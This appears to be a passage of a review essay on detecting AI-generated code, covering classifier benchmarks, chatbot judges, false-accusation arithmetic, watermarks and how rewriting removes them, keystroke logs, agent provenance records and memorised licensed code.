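*LLMSniffer* (Dihan and Muhtasim, 2026) describes a typical method. It starts with GraphCodeBERT, a model trained on a large body of code that can track where each variable gets its value. Comments are deleted so that the classifier can't rely on them, and the model turns the rest of the program into a list of 768 numbers. A first round of training adjusts the model until these lists are similar for programs of the same kind and different for programs of different kinds. A second round adds a small network that converts the list into a probability that the code is AI-generated.

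Dihan and Muhtasim's tool was right 94.65 per cent of the time on Python solutions to contest problems, half of them written by GPT-4. It was right 78 per cent of the time on a second benchmark, where the test programs came from a different source than the training programs. Each test used only about 300 programs, so neither figure is precise, but the drop is far too big to be chance. Dihan and Muhtasim warn against relying on the tool alone for any decision that matters to someone's studies or career.

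### SemEval and unfamiliar code

*SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest focused on that weakness, part of SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing. Teams received 500,000 labelled training snippets, all solutions to algorithmic problems, in Python (more than 90 per cent), C++ or Java. The 500,000 test snippets added five languages, including JavaScript and C, as well as research code and production software.

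The contest ranked teams by macro F1, a score based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged programs that really are generated, and recall is the share of generated programs that get flagged. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 score for generated code and the same score calculated for human code, so a detector can't score well by giving every program the same label.

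Random guessing scored 0.50 on this measure, and the organisers' baseline, a classifier of the usual type, scored 0.31. *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) came sixth of 81 entries with 0.737, and *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) came tenth with 0.698.

*Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) describes a student team's detector that had an F1 of 0.99 on code like its training data and 0.35 on other code. It still caught 88 per cent of the generated programs in the second group, but only by flagging so many that 78 per cent of the programs it flagged were written by humans.

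Differences between languages explain part of this. Ispas and Nisioi's best model misclassified 14 per cent of the C++ and Java programs it was tested on, and about 20 per cent of those in JavaScript and C, languages that were not in its training data. Another of their models misclassified 38 per cent of the JavaScript programs. Length is also an unreliable clue. Across the training data, AI programs averaged 1,053 characters and human programs 600, but in C++ and Java the human programs were longer.

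Choosing the threshold was nearly as important as choosing the model. Skurla and colleagues' system did no better than guessing when it flagged all code it rated above 50 per cent likely to be AI-generated. Its score reached 0.698 only when they made it flag just the code it rated 100 per cent likely. A teacher who buys a detector gets a threshold chosen using other people's code, and has no homework labelled as human or AI-written to check it with.

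The purpose of the code seems to matter even more than the language. For *AICD Bench*, a larger benchmark with 77 models and nine languages, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained a range of detectors on algorithmic exercises in three languages. The detectors' average macro F1 was 0.63 on other exercises in those languages and 0.42 on exercises in new languages. On research code and general software it was about 0.20, whether or not they had been trained on the language. Over the whole test, every trained detector did worse than random guessing.

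The researchers also found that much of what the detectors reacted to was programming-contest boilerplate, such as standard opening lines. Under new conditions, harmless words like "sum" and "summary" often pushed the detectors towards classifying code as AI-generated. The detectors had therefore learnt more about contest entries than about who had written them.

Detectors may cope better with new models than with new kinds of code. Xu and colleagues' method caught 79 per cent of programs that the four models in its training data had written from a description, and 80 per cent of those by four other models. Some ordinary classifiers did worse on the unfamiliar models, with one falling from 61 to 48 per cent. On a different collection of programs, however, one version of Xu and colleagues' method caught 14.5 per cent, rising to 94 per cent after the researchers retrained it on that collection.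 A detector trained on one course's homework could therefore work well on that course and poorly on another. To train its own, a course would need code known to be written by humans, and its old submissions are probably the only safe source.

### Files that people and models write together

Most of these tests so far have involved programs with a single author. Students and applicants often write part of a program and have a model finish it or tidy it up, and detectors mostly fail on this mixed code. Xu and colleagues tested detectors on it, using thresholds that flag 1 per cent of human files. DroidDetect, in the middle column, was the strongest of the existing classifiers they tried.

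| What the model did | Caught by DroidDetect | Caught by Xu and colleagues' token score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the whole file from a description | 68% | 79% |
| Rewrote a whole human file | 57% | 74% |
| Made many small changes to a human file | 20% | 31% |
| Finished a file that a person had started | 5% | 12% |
| Filled gaps inside a human file | 3% | 6% |

Generated code is harder to detect in a file that also contains human-written code. A detector that gives the whole file one score averages the generated part with the rest, so ten suspicious lines among ninety ordinary ones have little effect on the score. Those ten lines also look less suspicious than they would in a separate program, because a model that continues someone's code copies that person's naming style and layout.

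Scoring blocks of eight lines separately helped somewhat, raising the catch rate on finished files from 12 to 25.5 per cent. But showing those local scores to a teacher is risky. On human files from repositories created before 2022, the researchers' line-by-line version wrongly marked 17 per cent of lines as generated. At that rate, a twenty-line program written by a person would have three or four lines highlighted, and the highlights would look like precise evidence.

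Other detectors err by overstating how much of the code is AI-generated. *AICD Bench* tested detectors on sorting programs into four classes: human, AI, mixed, and AI code made to pass for human. The best detector, ModernBERT, gave one of the three AI labels to 23 per cent of the human programs and called 58 per cent of the mixed programs fully AI-generated. A student who was allowed to use a chatbot for one function, and disclosed it, could be accused of generating the whole program. Skurla and colleagues, whose system came fifth of 32 in SemEval's version of this test, likewise found that mixed code was the hardest to identify and was most often confused with fully generated code.

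Rewriting generated code also makes detectors less accurate. The loss varies by detector and is smaller for one trained partly on disguised code. Dihan and Muhtasim consider it an open question how well their own tool resists deliberate rewriting. Detectors will therefore tend to catch people who made no effort to avoid detection.

### Asking a chatbot who wrote it

A teacher without a detector can paste the program into a chatbot and ask whether AI wrote it. Djire compared this approach with specialised detectors in October 2026, and the results look impressive at first. The test used 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one from each of seven code generators. For each generator, a detector had to tell the 18 generated programs from the 18 human ones.

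Two specialised detectors, GPTSniffer and one that Djire calls DetectCodeGPT, had an accuracy of 0.50 for all seven generators. Their F1 for recognising human code was 0.00. They had labelled nearly everything as AI-generated, which is right half the time if half the programs are AI-generated. In a class, they would have flagged the work of practically every honest student. GPT-5-mini, simply asked whether a model had written the code, was right between 76 and 96 per cent of the time.

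Djire concludes that detectors stop working as new models replace the ones they were built for. The data don't really test this. The generators include StarCoder, Code Llama and the original ChatGPT, all of which are old, and GPTSniffer was designed to recognise ChatGPT's code. It failed to recognise human code, and new models would not explain that failure. The experiment is better evidence that a detector can fail when it is used on a new set of programs, as in SemEval.

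The experiment is also very small. Every comparison used the same 18 human solutions, so a detector's errors on them were repeated in all seven comparisons. Djire's citation for DetectCodeGPT is to a paper about a different detector, so it is unclear which one failed. The dataset has been public since 2024, and GPT-5-mini may have been trained on some of the solutions.

The other seven chatbots' results are a reason not to generalise from GPT-5-mini. Llama classified almost all the code as AI-generated, while Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-3.5 leaned heavily towards classifying it as human-written. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy ranged from 33 to 71 per cent. Gemini-3-Flash was right only 8 per cent of the time on code from Amazon's CodeWhisperer, so reversing its answers there would have matched GPT-5-mini's accuracy.

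Telling chatbots what to look for didn't reliably help either. When Djire told the models to look first at comments, names and keywords, Claude Sonnet 5's score on ChatGPT's code rose from 71 to 94 per cent. But when GPT-5-mini was told to consider the program's purpose as well, its F1 for human code fell from at least 0.75 to no more than 0.40. On *AICD Bench*, Gemini-2.5-Flash beat every detector that Orel and colleagues had trained, but its macro F1 was only 0.62.

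A chatbot will also give reasons for its verdict, and they may sound convincing even when the verdict is wrong. The only way to know whether a particular model and prompt work is to test them on programs of known origin from the same course.

### How many honest students get accused

Suppose a course receives 500 submissions, 100 of them generated, and its detector catches 85 per cent of generated code and wrongly flags 10 per cent of human code. It flags 85 generated programs and 40 human-written ones. Nearly one in three of the 125 flagged students did nothing wrong.

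With a base rate of 10 per cent instead of 20, the same detector would flag about 43 generated programs and 45 honest ones.

Here is the original course again, with error rates from real tests. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report one of the better results on the contest's unfamiliar code, a macro F1 of 0.845, but their system wrongly flagged 24 per cent of human programs. (Their overall accuracy figure doesn't fit their other numbers, so these are approximate.)

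| Detector and type of code | Generated programs flagged | Honest programs flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 85 | 40 | 32% |
| Chauhan and Nur, unfamiliar code | 94 | 96 | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues, whole generated files | 79 | 4 | 5% |
| Xu and colleagues, files a model finished | 12 | 4 | 25% |

The result in the third row is good enough to be useful, provided the 1 per cent error rate holds for the course's own students. In the fourth row, the same detector at the same threshold misses 88 of the 100 students who used a model.

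These figures are for a single assignment, and small error rates add up over a semester. If a detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest work and its mistakes are independent, an honest student has a 78.5 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 12) of getting through 12 assignments without a flag. The other 21.5 per cent of honest students would be flagged at least once. To keep that share below 1 per cent, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest submission in 1,200.

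If mistaken flags are independent, acting only on a second flag cuts the share of honest students who get in trouble from 21.5 to about 2.3 per cent. But they may not be independent, because a student who writes in an unusual way in September will probably still do so in November. The second flag then largely repeats the first, though it will look like a pattern to the teacher.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

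There is some evidence that detectors' mistakes depend on how people write code. Chauhan and Nur describe a human solution, a single compact line with no comments, that their system classified as AI-generated. Orel and colleagues found some human programs that all their detectors flagged as AI, but no AI program that all of them missed. When they read those human programs, they saw no boilerplate, odd names or other typical signs of AI. The code was unlike the human code in the training data. So running a suspicious program through more detectors won't necessarily settle whether AI wrote it, because they may all make the same mistake for the same reason.

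The best evidence on error rates for real human code comes from Xu and colleagues' 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. With thresholds set in advance to flag 1 per cent, the versions of their method flagged between 0.55 and 0.81 per cent overall. The rates varied by language, with the token score wrongly flagging 0.3 per cent of Python files, 1.4 per cent of PHP and 1.9 per cent of Objective-C. Another version flagged 4.3 per cent of Dart files, nearly eight times its average. Some of these samples were small, with only 255 files in Dart, but the researchers warn that a single threshold disadvantages people who use less common languages.

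Those files are also a poor guide to homework. Most people who publish a repository are past their first programming course, and beginners' code is different enough that its error rate could be well above or below 1 per cent. None of these tests compared groups of students, so it isn't known whether false positives are more common among beginners, those who learnt to program elsewhere or those who write their comments in a second language.

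There is more evidence on detecting AI-written essays than AI-written code, but it would be a mistake to apply it to code. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, very rarely labelled application essays from before ChatGPT as AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the same two products on abstracts of academic papers from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9 per cent and GPTZero 8.9 per cent, with much higher rates outside science and engineering. Some of those abstracts may have been written with AI, so the figures aren't error rates, but the gap between subjects is at least a reason to check the detectors for bias.

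GPTZero was also the third detector in Djire's comparison, which tested it on code. Its scores there correspond to recognising 3 of the 18 human solutions and wrongly flagging the other 15 as AI-generated. A university that licensed GPTZero because of its record with essays would have no grounds for using it on programs.

Before acting on a detector's flags, staff on a course with proctored exams could run the detector on code that each student wrote under supervision. If it also flags a student's exam answers, a flag on that student's homework is very weak evidence that the code was generated.

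## Watermarks and records made while code is written

Detectors can give only a best guess about where a finished program came from. It may be better to collect evidence earlier, while a person is writing the code or a model is generating it. A model can put a hidden pattern into its output, an editor can log every keystroke, and a coding agent can record which lines it wrote.

### How a watermark works

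A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets someone with a secret key recognise a model's output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the method that most later ones build on. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the key and the immediately preceding text to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red one by e^δ. The split changes from token to token, so a reader without the key doesn't see the same words recurring.

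A δ of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. Suppose the model would otherwise call a variable "rows" or "items" equally often, and only "rows" is green. With the watermark, it picks "rows" 88 per cent of the time. But if a colon is red and had a 99.9 per cent probability before the watermark, the model still writes it more than 99 per cent of the time.

Anyone with the key can repeat the splits, count the green tokens and calculate:

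z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens checked, g is how many of them are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone who writes without knowing the key will use green tokens about γ of the time, so unmarked text should contain about γT of them. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text, so z is how many standard deviations g is above γT.

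With γ = 0.5, a text with 65 green tokens out of 100 has 15 more than expected, and z is 3. A text with 13 out of 20 has the same share of green tokens, but z is only 1.3, and unmarked text would score at least that high about 13 per cent of the time. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* gives a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 for a threshold of z > 4. A 20-token text would need 19 green tokens to exceed that threshold, and homework exercises aren't much longer. In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) found that the human solutions to three standard sets of Python problems averaged 57 tokens. At that length, 44 tokens would have to be green.

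This test is attractive because its false positives don't depend on how a person writes. Other detectors may flag a student for compact code or an unusual style, but a student who doesn't know the key can't favour green tokens. The theoretical false positive rate is only an approximation, however. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) tried the z-test on 500 unmarked texts at three thresholds, and the test flagged more than the theory predicted each time, including 12 texts at the strictest. Code could make this worse, because the formula assumes tokens are independent and a program that repeats a line also repeats its pattern of green tokens. A course could measure the real rate on submissions from before ChatGPT, which can't contain a watermark.

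### Marking code without breaking it

A model has few free choices when it writes code, and a watermark that favours green tokens in the wrong place can break the program. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the correct next word was "sum", but it was on the red list, so the model wrote "mean" and the program failed.

Lee and colleagues' method, SWEET, favours green tokens only where the model's probabilities are spread out, not where one token is nearly certain. The test also leaves out the nearly certain tokens, so they don't dilute the result. Lee and colleagues compared SWEET with the original method on StarCoder, a coding model from 2023. They made both marks strong enough that a marked program scored higher than a human-written one at least 90 per cent of the time, then measured how many problems the model solved at its first attempt.

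| Problem set | No watermark | Original method | SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short functions) | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| MBPP (basic exercises) | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

SWEET barely reduced the number of correct answers the model gave on HumanEval, but cut it by more than a quarter on DS-1000. With the threshold set to flag fewer than 5 per cent of human-written programs, SWEET caught 84 per cent of the watermarked programs on HumanEval, 55 per cent on MBPP and 65 per cent on DS-1000. Because wrong flags add up over a semester, a teacher would need a much stricter threshold, which would catch fewer watermarked programs.

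StarCoder failed most of these problems, so watermarking may affect current models quite differently. A better model might lose fewer correct answers because it can continue the code correctly in several ways. Its token choices might also be more certain, which would make its code harder to watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) notes that a watermark cannot shift a nearly certain choice.

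Other schemes mark the code after the model has written it. They choose between versions that do the same thing, such as two names for a variable or two forms of a loop, and each choice can carry part of a hidden message. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 99.7 per cent of programs still work after being marked this way. *PromptMark* (2026) describes a scheme that needs only instructions to the model. A secret key selects a set of letters, and the prompt tells the model to use names that begin with them. The software then runs the program's tests and returns it to the model if it fails or has too few such names. A university that provides its own chatbot could perhaps mark code this way without waiting for the company behind the model.

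### What survives editing

Most watermarks for code don't survive much editing. *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024), the first study of the question, found that realistic changes to a program easily spoil detection. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) found that deleting comments considerably weakened SWEET and a similar scheme. Renaming variables also weakens SWEET. *MATRIX* (2026) explains that a new name may take up five tokens where the old one took two, which misaligns the test. People make changes like these for good reasons, so a missing watermark doesn't suggest that anyone tried to hide something.

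The results are more mixed when another model rewrites the code. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) tested this on 250 marked programs. About 33 per cent of the marks survived rewriting by GPT-3.5, but essentially none survived GPT-4.1 or two other stronger models. GPT-3.5 had often left some variable names unchanged.

That may explain why *SWaRL* (2026) reports a much more durable mark. After rewriting, its detection score fell by only 3 per cent on one set of problems and 9 per cent on another, but the rewriting model had 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Zhang and Li's team tested RoCoMark against five models, including GPT-5.5. After rewriting, a marked program scored higher than an unmarked one 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. That accuracy might be useful to a company looking for copies of its code across thousands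 of files, but it is far too low to support an accusation against one student.

A watermark would therefore mostly catch people who hand in a model's code unchanged. There may be many of them, since some Purdue students submitted homework with comments that named the AI model.

### Every provider would have to take part

Students can choose which model to use, so a watermark in one company's output can identify only some of the generated code. Suppose that models with watermarks write 60 per cent of the generated submissions in a course, and that a test for the watermarks catches 80 per cent of those. The test catches 48 per cent of all generated submissions. If one submission in five is generated and the test almost never flags honest work, a flag is strong evidence that the code was generated. A clear result is much weaker evidence of honest work, because it lowers the probability of generated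 code from 20 per cent to only about 12 per cent.

Some models will probably never leave a watermark, because a person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the software that picks the tokens and can leave the watermark out. Where there is a watermark, detecting it takes a key. If the company publishes the key, anyone can check whether a change to the code has removed the watermark. If the company keeps it secret, teachers have to rely on the company to run the test.

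Outsiders have difficulty finding out which companies watermark their output. *Watermark Claims Under Test* examines one method, which repeatedly prompts a model to choose a word after a short text and looks for preferences that shift when the text changes. The method works only if the model's choice is uncertain, and some ordinary preferences look the same as those caused by a watermark.

### The EU marking duty

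A law could require every provider to take part, as the European Union's AI Act does for other kinds of output. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to give people a way to detect the mark. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to those on the market before August.

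The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, published in July 2026, exclude source code from the transparency duty, along with any comments that form an integral part of it. According to the guidelines, the duty is meant to protect people from deception, so it doesn't target content that people aren't supposed to interpret or act on, and code is for a computer to run. That reasoning fits homework, hiring tests and kernel patches poorly, because a person reads them before judging the author.

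The law firm William Fry expects the marking requirement to still cover separate documentation and explanations. If that is right, a chatbot that writes a sorting function and then describes it has to mark the description but not the function, which is usually all that students hand in.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is voluntary, covers the same four kinds of output as the Act and adds no obligations to it. According to the law firm Reed Smith, providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work across companies. Teachers could then check prose for watermarks without asking each company separately, but they couldn't check code this way.

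Article 50 also does not require the person who submits code to disclose anything. Its duties for users concern deepfakes and some published text, and it exempts personal use, which the guidelines illustrate with students who write homework with AI. Extending the marking duty to code would still leave gaps, because the guidelines exempt anyone who releases an open-source model that isn't a complete AI system.

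### Keystroke logs and replay

A teacher can learn something from how a program developed even if the code has no watermark. Some student editors log the time of every edit and its position in the code, so the teacher can replay the work from the first line. For the beginner whose function put 10 March before 9 March, a replay would show the mistake, several attempts to fix it and the moment she stopped comparing dates as text, none of which appears in her finished program. Saved versions give less detail. Purdue's Argus program, for instance, looks for bursts of new lines between commits, but a commit doesn't record whether the student typed or pasted them.

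*PasteTrace* describes an editor that logs each edit and hides an identifier in any code a student copies, using characters that take up no space on the screen. When another student pastes that code into the same editor, the log shows whose project it came from. The editor never compares students' programs, so it does not implicate two students who independently write the same code. However, email programs remove the hidden characters, so emailed code appears to come from outside the editor, as code from a chatbot would.

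The log can't show what happened outside the editor, so pasted code may be the teacher's starter code or work the student did in a different editor. Pasting is also very common. In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*, pasted characters made up 61 per cent of everything students entered in the earlier class and 68 per cent once the course allowed AI. Some students in the earlier class may have used AI too, but much of the pasting was probably students moving their own code around.

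Suppose that 80 per cent of generated submissions and 20 per cent of honest ones contain a large paste from outside the editor. The likelihood ratio is then 4. In a course where one submission in five is generated, a large paste raises the probability that a submission was generated from 20 to 50 per cent. That would justify asking the student where the code came from, but not penalising them.

### Retyped code and forged logs

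Students can also retype a chatbot's answer. About half of the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did this, though they had no reason to hide their use of AI. Retyping leaves no paste in the log, so a reviewer has to judge from the typing rhythm and the order in which the lines appeared. Someone who copies from another window might type steadily from top to bottom and delete very little, but a good programmer who finds the exercise easy, or a student who worked out the answer on paper, might do the same.

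*Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) says keystroke patterns can reliably distinguish copying an essay from drafting one, but it bases this on a study that was still in preparation. Even a well-tested result for essays might not hold for code, because programmers jump between functions and editors fill in brackets and names automatically.

A course could measure its own error rates by asking some volunteers to solve an exercise and others to retype a solution, then counting how often reviewers of the logs confuse the two. The false positive rate would matter most, because a replay looks so much like direct evidence that reviewers may forget they are interpreting it.

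A student might also fake the log. *Detecting Plagiarism based on the Creation Process* (2016) argued that forging a log by hand takes much more work than disguising a finished program, particularly when many students do the same exercise and their logs look alike. It added that this holds only if nobody generates logs automatically. Coding agents have made that exception more important, because even an agent not told to imitate a student leaves a history of errors and repairs. Timing may still reveal the agent, since it can finish in minutes what takes a beginner an evening.

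### Privacy

Keystroke logs record details that teachers don't need for marking homework, such as how late a student was working, how long they got stuck and what they deleted. Removing names may not make the logs anonymous. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* finds that each person's typing stays similar from one essay to the next, and proposes using this to check a test taker's identity. The same method could link an unnamed log to the student who typed it.

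Universities can also use the logs for other purposes. *Predicting Struggling Students in CS1 Programming Using Keystroke-Level Editing Features* (2026) used the logs of 507 beginners at a Brazilian university to predict who would struggle. Many students would welcome that if it got them help early, but a student who has accepted logging as a check on cheating hasn't necessarily agreed to this use. *From Idea to Classroom in Days* (2026) describes using AI to build a viewer for editor logs, so a teacher may now need little time or money to start examining them.

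Logging is also likely to be harder on students who dictate code or use other assistive software. Their logs will be unusual, and a course that requires a particular editor may exclude the software they depend on.

A replay of the log recorded while a student wrote the code may be the best defence for an honest student whom a detector has flagged. As a compromise, students could keep their own logs and show them only if someone questions their work. This limits what the university collects, but students could then alter the logs, and a teacher might start to suspect anyone without one. The case for logging is strongest when the log covers only the editor, the university deletes it once the time for appeals has passed, and the student can watch the same replay as the teacher.

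### Line-by-line records from coding agents

Professional programmers are unlikely to accept keystroke logging, and some tools made for them are marketed as not using it. Git AI, an open-source add-on for the version-control program Git, is advertised as having "No filewatchers or keyloggers". It relies on the coding agent to report what it wrote, rather than trying to detect AI-generated code from its style.

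Each time an agent edits a file, Git AI compares the file with its previous state and labels the new lines as AI-written. It labels changes made between the agent's edits as human. When the programmer commits the work, Git AI saves these labels in a note attached to the commit. For a 30-line file, the note might attribute lines 1 to 8 and 10 to 21 to one session with an agent and the other lines to a second session. The note also identifies the model and can link to the whole conversation. Git normally doesn't carry these notes over when a programmer reorganises a project's history, so Git AI copies them across, though it can't yet do this for a few operations.

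Git AI's "human" label means only that no connected agent reported writing the line. If a programmer copies a function from a chatbot in a web browser, Git AI would presumably record it as human work. According to an earlier version of Git AI's documentation, copying AI code to another place also lost its attribution, and formatting tools could change the label on AI lines to human. So although the record is good evidence of any AI use it shows, a lack of recorded AI use is weak evidence that the programmer worked unaided.

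Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the maker of a popular AI code editor, would let different tools share such records. It labels code as human, AI, mixed or unknown, although "mixed" could describe anything from one corrected typo to a complete rewrite. Each record can also contain a fingerprint of the lines' content, which helps to find them after they move. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the standard's supporters. The draft lets each tool decide where to store the records and what happens to them when a project's history changes.

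The link to the conversation could help a teacher because, unlike a list of AI-written lines, it shows what a student asked the assistant to do. An automatic record could also help maintainers, since contributors wouldn't have to remember which parts they generated, as they do when they label a commit by hand.

### Who can delete the records

All this assumes that the record is complete and that nobody has changed it. Git AI keeps its notes in the project's repository by default, and programmers can delete or rewrite the notes in their own copies before sharing the work. The commit will look the same because the note isn't part of it. Git AI's earlier documentation says that the records "should be treated as immutable", but nothing in the storage enforces this. Notes can also get lost by accident. Linux kernel contributors usually send their changes by email, which leaves the notes out unless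 the contributor includes them.

*agent-trace CLI*, a tool based on Cursor's draft, writes its records to a folder in the programmer's home directory, where the programmer can easily edit them. Cursor's format has no field for a digital signature, which would reveal later changes. *agentdiff* signs its records, but a signature can't show that the tool failed to make a record, and a programmer who holds the signing key could sign a false one.

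An employer can avoid much of this problem by keeping the records itself. Git AI offers a hosted store for large teams, and companies can install the tool on every programmer's computer. Cursor has a separate dashboard for business customers. It calculates how much of their committed code AI wrote, according to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*. A programmer can't easily rewrite records on someone else's server, although the employer or the vendor might be able to. Universities could do the same by having students work on a server that stores the history, as Purdue does.

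Maintainers of open projects and employers reading job applications have no such control. They receive work done on a stranger's computer, along with whatever records the stranger chose to keep.

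## When generated code repeats someone else's code

A coding agent's log can show which lines of a file a model wrote, but not where those lines came from. Models sometimes reproduce code from their training data without the author's name or licence. Someone who submits that code is presenting a stranger's work as their own, probably without knowing it.

### How a model memorises code

Training makes a model more likely to generate text like its training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely defines memorisation as unusually high probability on particular sequences from that data. Small differences in the probability of each token matter because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. If a model gives each token of a 100-token function a probability of 0.9, it will write exactly that function about once in 38,000 attempts. At 0.99, it will do so more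 than a third of the time.

Researchers test for memorised code by giving a model the start of a file from its training data and checking whether it writes the rest, because they usually can't find where the model stores a memorised function. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls memorisation found this way discoverable memorisation.

Models are most likely to repeat code that many projects have copied, because it appears many times in their training data. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, found that Python functions one model repeated almost word for word had 4.8 near-copies on average in its training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it didn't reproduce. Licence notices are an extreme case because they appear at the top of so many files. But *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports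 that models also memorise some unique snippets, so they can repeat rare code too.

### How often it happens

Estimates of how often generated code repeats someone else's code range from under 1 per cent of functions to more than 50 per cent, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a match.

In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked for a definition of copying that would rule out coincidence. They had a model complete 10,000 Python functions from its training data and 10,000 that were almost certainly not in it. Similarity alone didn't separate the two groups, because the model occasionally reproduced a function from the second group exactly. They therefore counted a match only if the original function had more than ten lines and several branches, the text was more than 60 per cent similar, and at least one comment was identical. All 24 functions that matched under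 this definition came from the training data.

In a second round, with new functions and an additional model, all 33 matches did too. Five developers and three lawyers compared those 33 pairs without knowing their origin. On average, they ruled out independent creation for 32. The researchers then tested 14 models on 4,187 functions from widely copied files.

Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, had GPT-4 write Java methods (functions within a larger unit called a class) from published copyleft projects. The prompt contained the method's first line and description, either alone or with the rest of the class. They requested each method five times and measured similarity with JPlag, the program that Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues used on Dutch homework.

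Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial products in *An Empirical Study of Code Clones from Commercial AI Code Generators*. They counted generated code that matched existing code except for layout, comments and identifier names.

Meeus and colleagues tried to rule out coincidental matches by comparing each of four open models with an earlier version that hadn't yet trained on the code. They counted a function only if the later version reproduced it and the earlier one didn't. They also looked for functions that behave alike but are written differently, by having a coding agent run the original function and the model's function on the same inputs and compare the results.

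| Study | What counted as a match | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Gao's team | Long, branching function with similar text and an identical comment | 0–2.2% |
| Colombo and colleagues | JPlag similarity above 0.7, averaged over five answers | 1.5% |
| Colombo and colleagues | The same, for the closest of the five answers | 3.4% |
| Colombo and colleagues | The closest of five answers, with the rest of the class in the prompt | 19.5% |
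| Wu and colleagues | Identical apart from layout, comments and names | up to 7.5% |
| Meeus and colleagues | Nearly the same text, which the earlier version didn't write | 0.3–1.0% |
| Meeus and colleagues | Same behaviour in different text, which the earlier version didn't produce | 0.3–3.4% |

The highest of Colombo and colleagues' three figures is 13 times the lowest, though all three come from the same model and largely the same methods. Memorisation may not explain the whole rise to 19.5 per cent. The rest of a class shows which helper functions exist and how the author names things, which may leave only one obvious way to write the missing method. The researchers didn't compare their results with results on code that GPT-4 had never seen, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. According to their summary, an earlier test, *CodeIPPrompt*, found a rate above 50 per cent for copyleft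 code.

Most of these rates probably overstate the risk in everyday use. Xu and Gao's team, Colombo and colleagues, and Meeus and colleagues all gave the model the opening of a real published function, which is a far stronger cue than a request like "sort these by date". Xu and Gao's team also chose functions from files that had typically spread to dozens of projects. Even so, at a rate of 1 per cent per function, a project with 200 generated functions would contain about two repeated ones.

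The commercial models that Xu and Gao's team and Colombo's team tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones could repeat more code or less. Larger models tend to memorise more. In Meeus and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model repeated the text of up to 50 per cent fewer functions than a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. But companies may have trained their newer models to repeat less.

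### Copying or the only sensible solution

Short programs often match by coincidence, and copyright law allows for this. It protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself, and people who independently write the same thing haven't copied each other. Xu and Gao's team explain that someone alleging infringement normally has to show that the other party had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Without evidence of access, the similarity must be so striking that independent creation is implausible.

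Length helps to tell the two apart, but arbitrary details help more. Two programmers may well choose the same loop, but they are unlikely to write the same joke in a comment or make the same spelling mistake. In one of Meeus and colleagues' examples, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities, and the model reproduced them in a completely reorganised program. The earlier version of the model wrote unrelated logic.

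Even an arbitrary detail in generated code may not identify the source. Colombo and colleagues give the example of a method called minimumBribes, for which GPT-4 produced nearly the same code as a copyleft project, including the same message, "Too chaotic". GPT-4 could hardly have produced that message from the prompt alone. But the method solves a popular exercise on the practice site HackerRank, which specifies the message, and many people have published solutions. The exercise was almost certainly in GPT-4's training data, though not necessarily through the copyleft project.

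A model can also complete a text word for word without having seen that exact text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues that found cases of this. It also describes an experiment to reproduce the finding by removing every exact copy of 1,000 memorised sequences from a model's training data. One possible explanation is that near-copies remain in the data. If so, it would be even harder to tell whose code the model repeated.

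### What open-source licences require

Permissive licences still have conditions. The common Apache 2.0 licence requires anyone who redistributes the code to keep the attribution notices and state what they changed. The GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to license it on the same terms and provide the source code. A company that finds a substantial GPL function in its closed-source product may have to choose between releasing source code and replacing the function.

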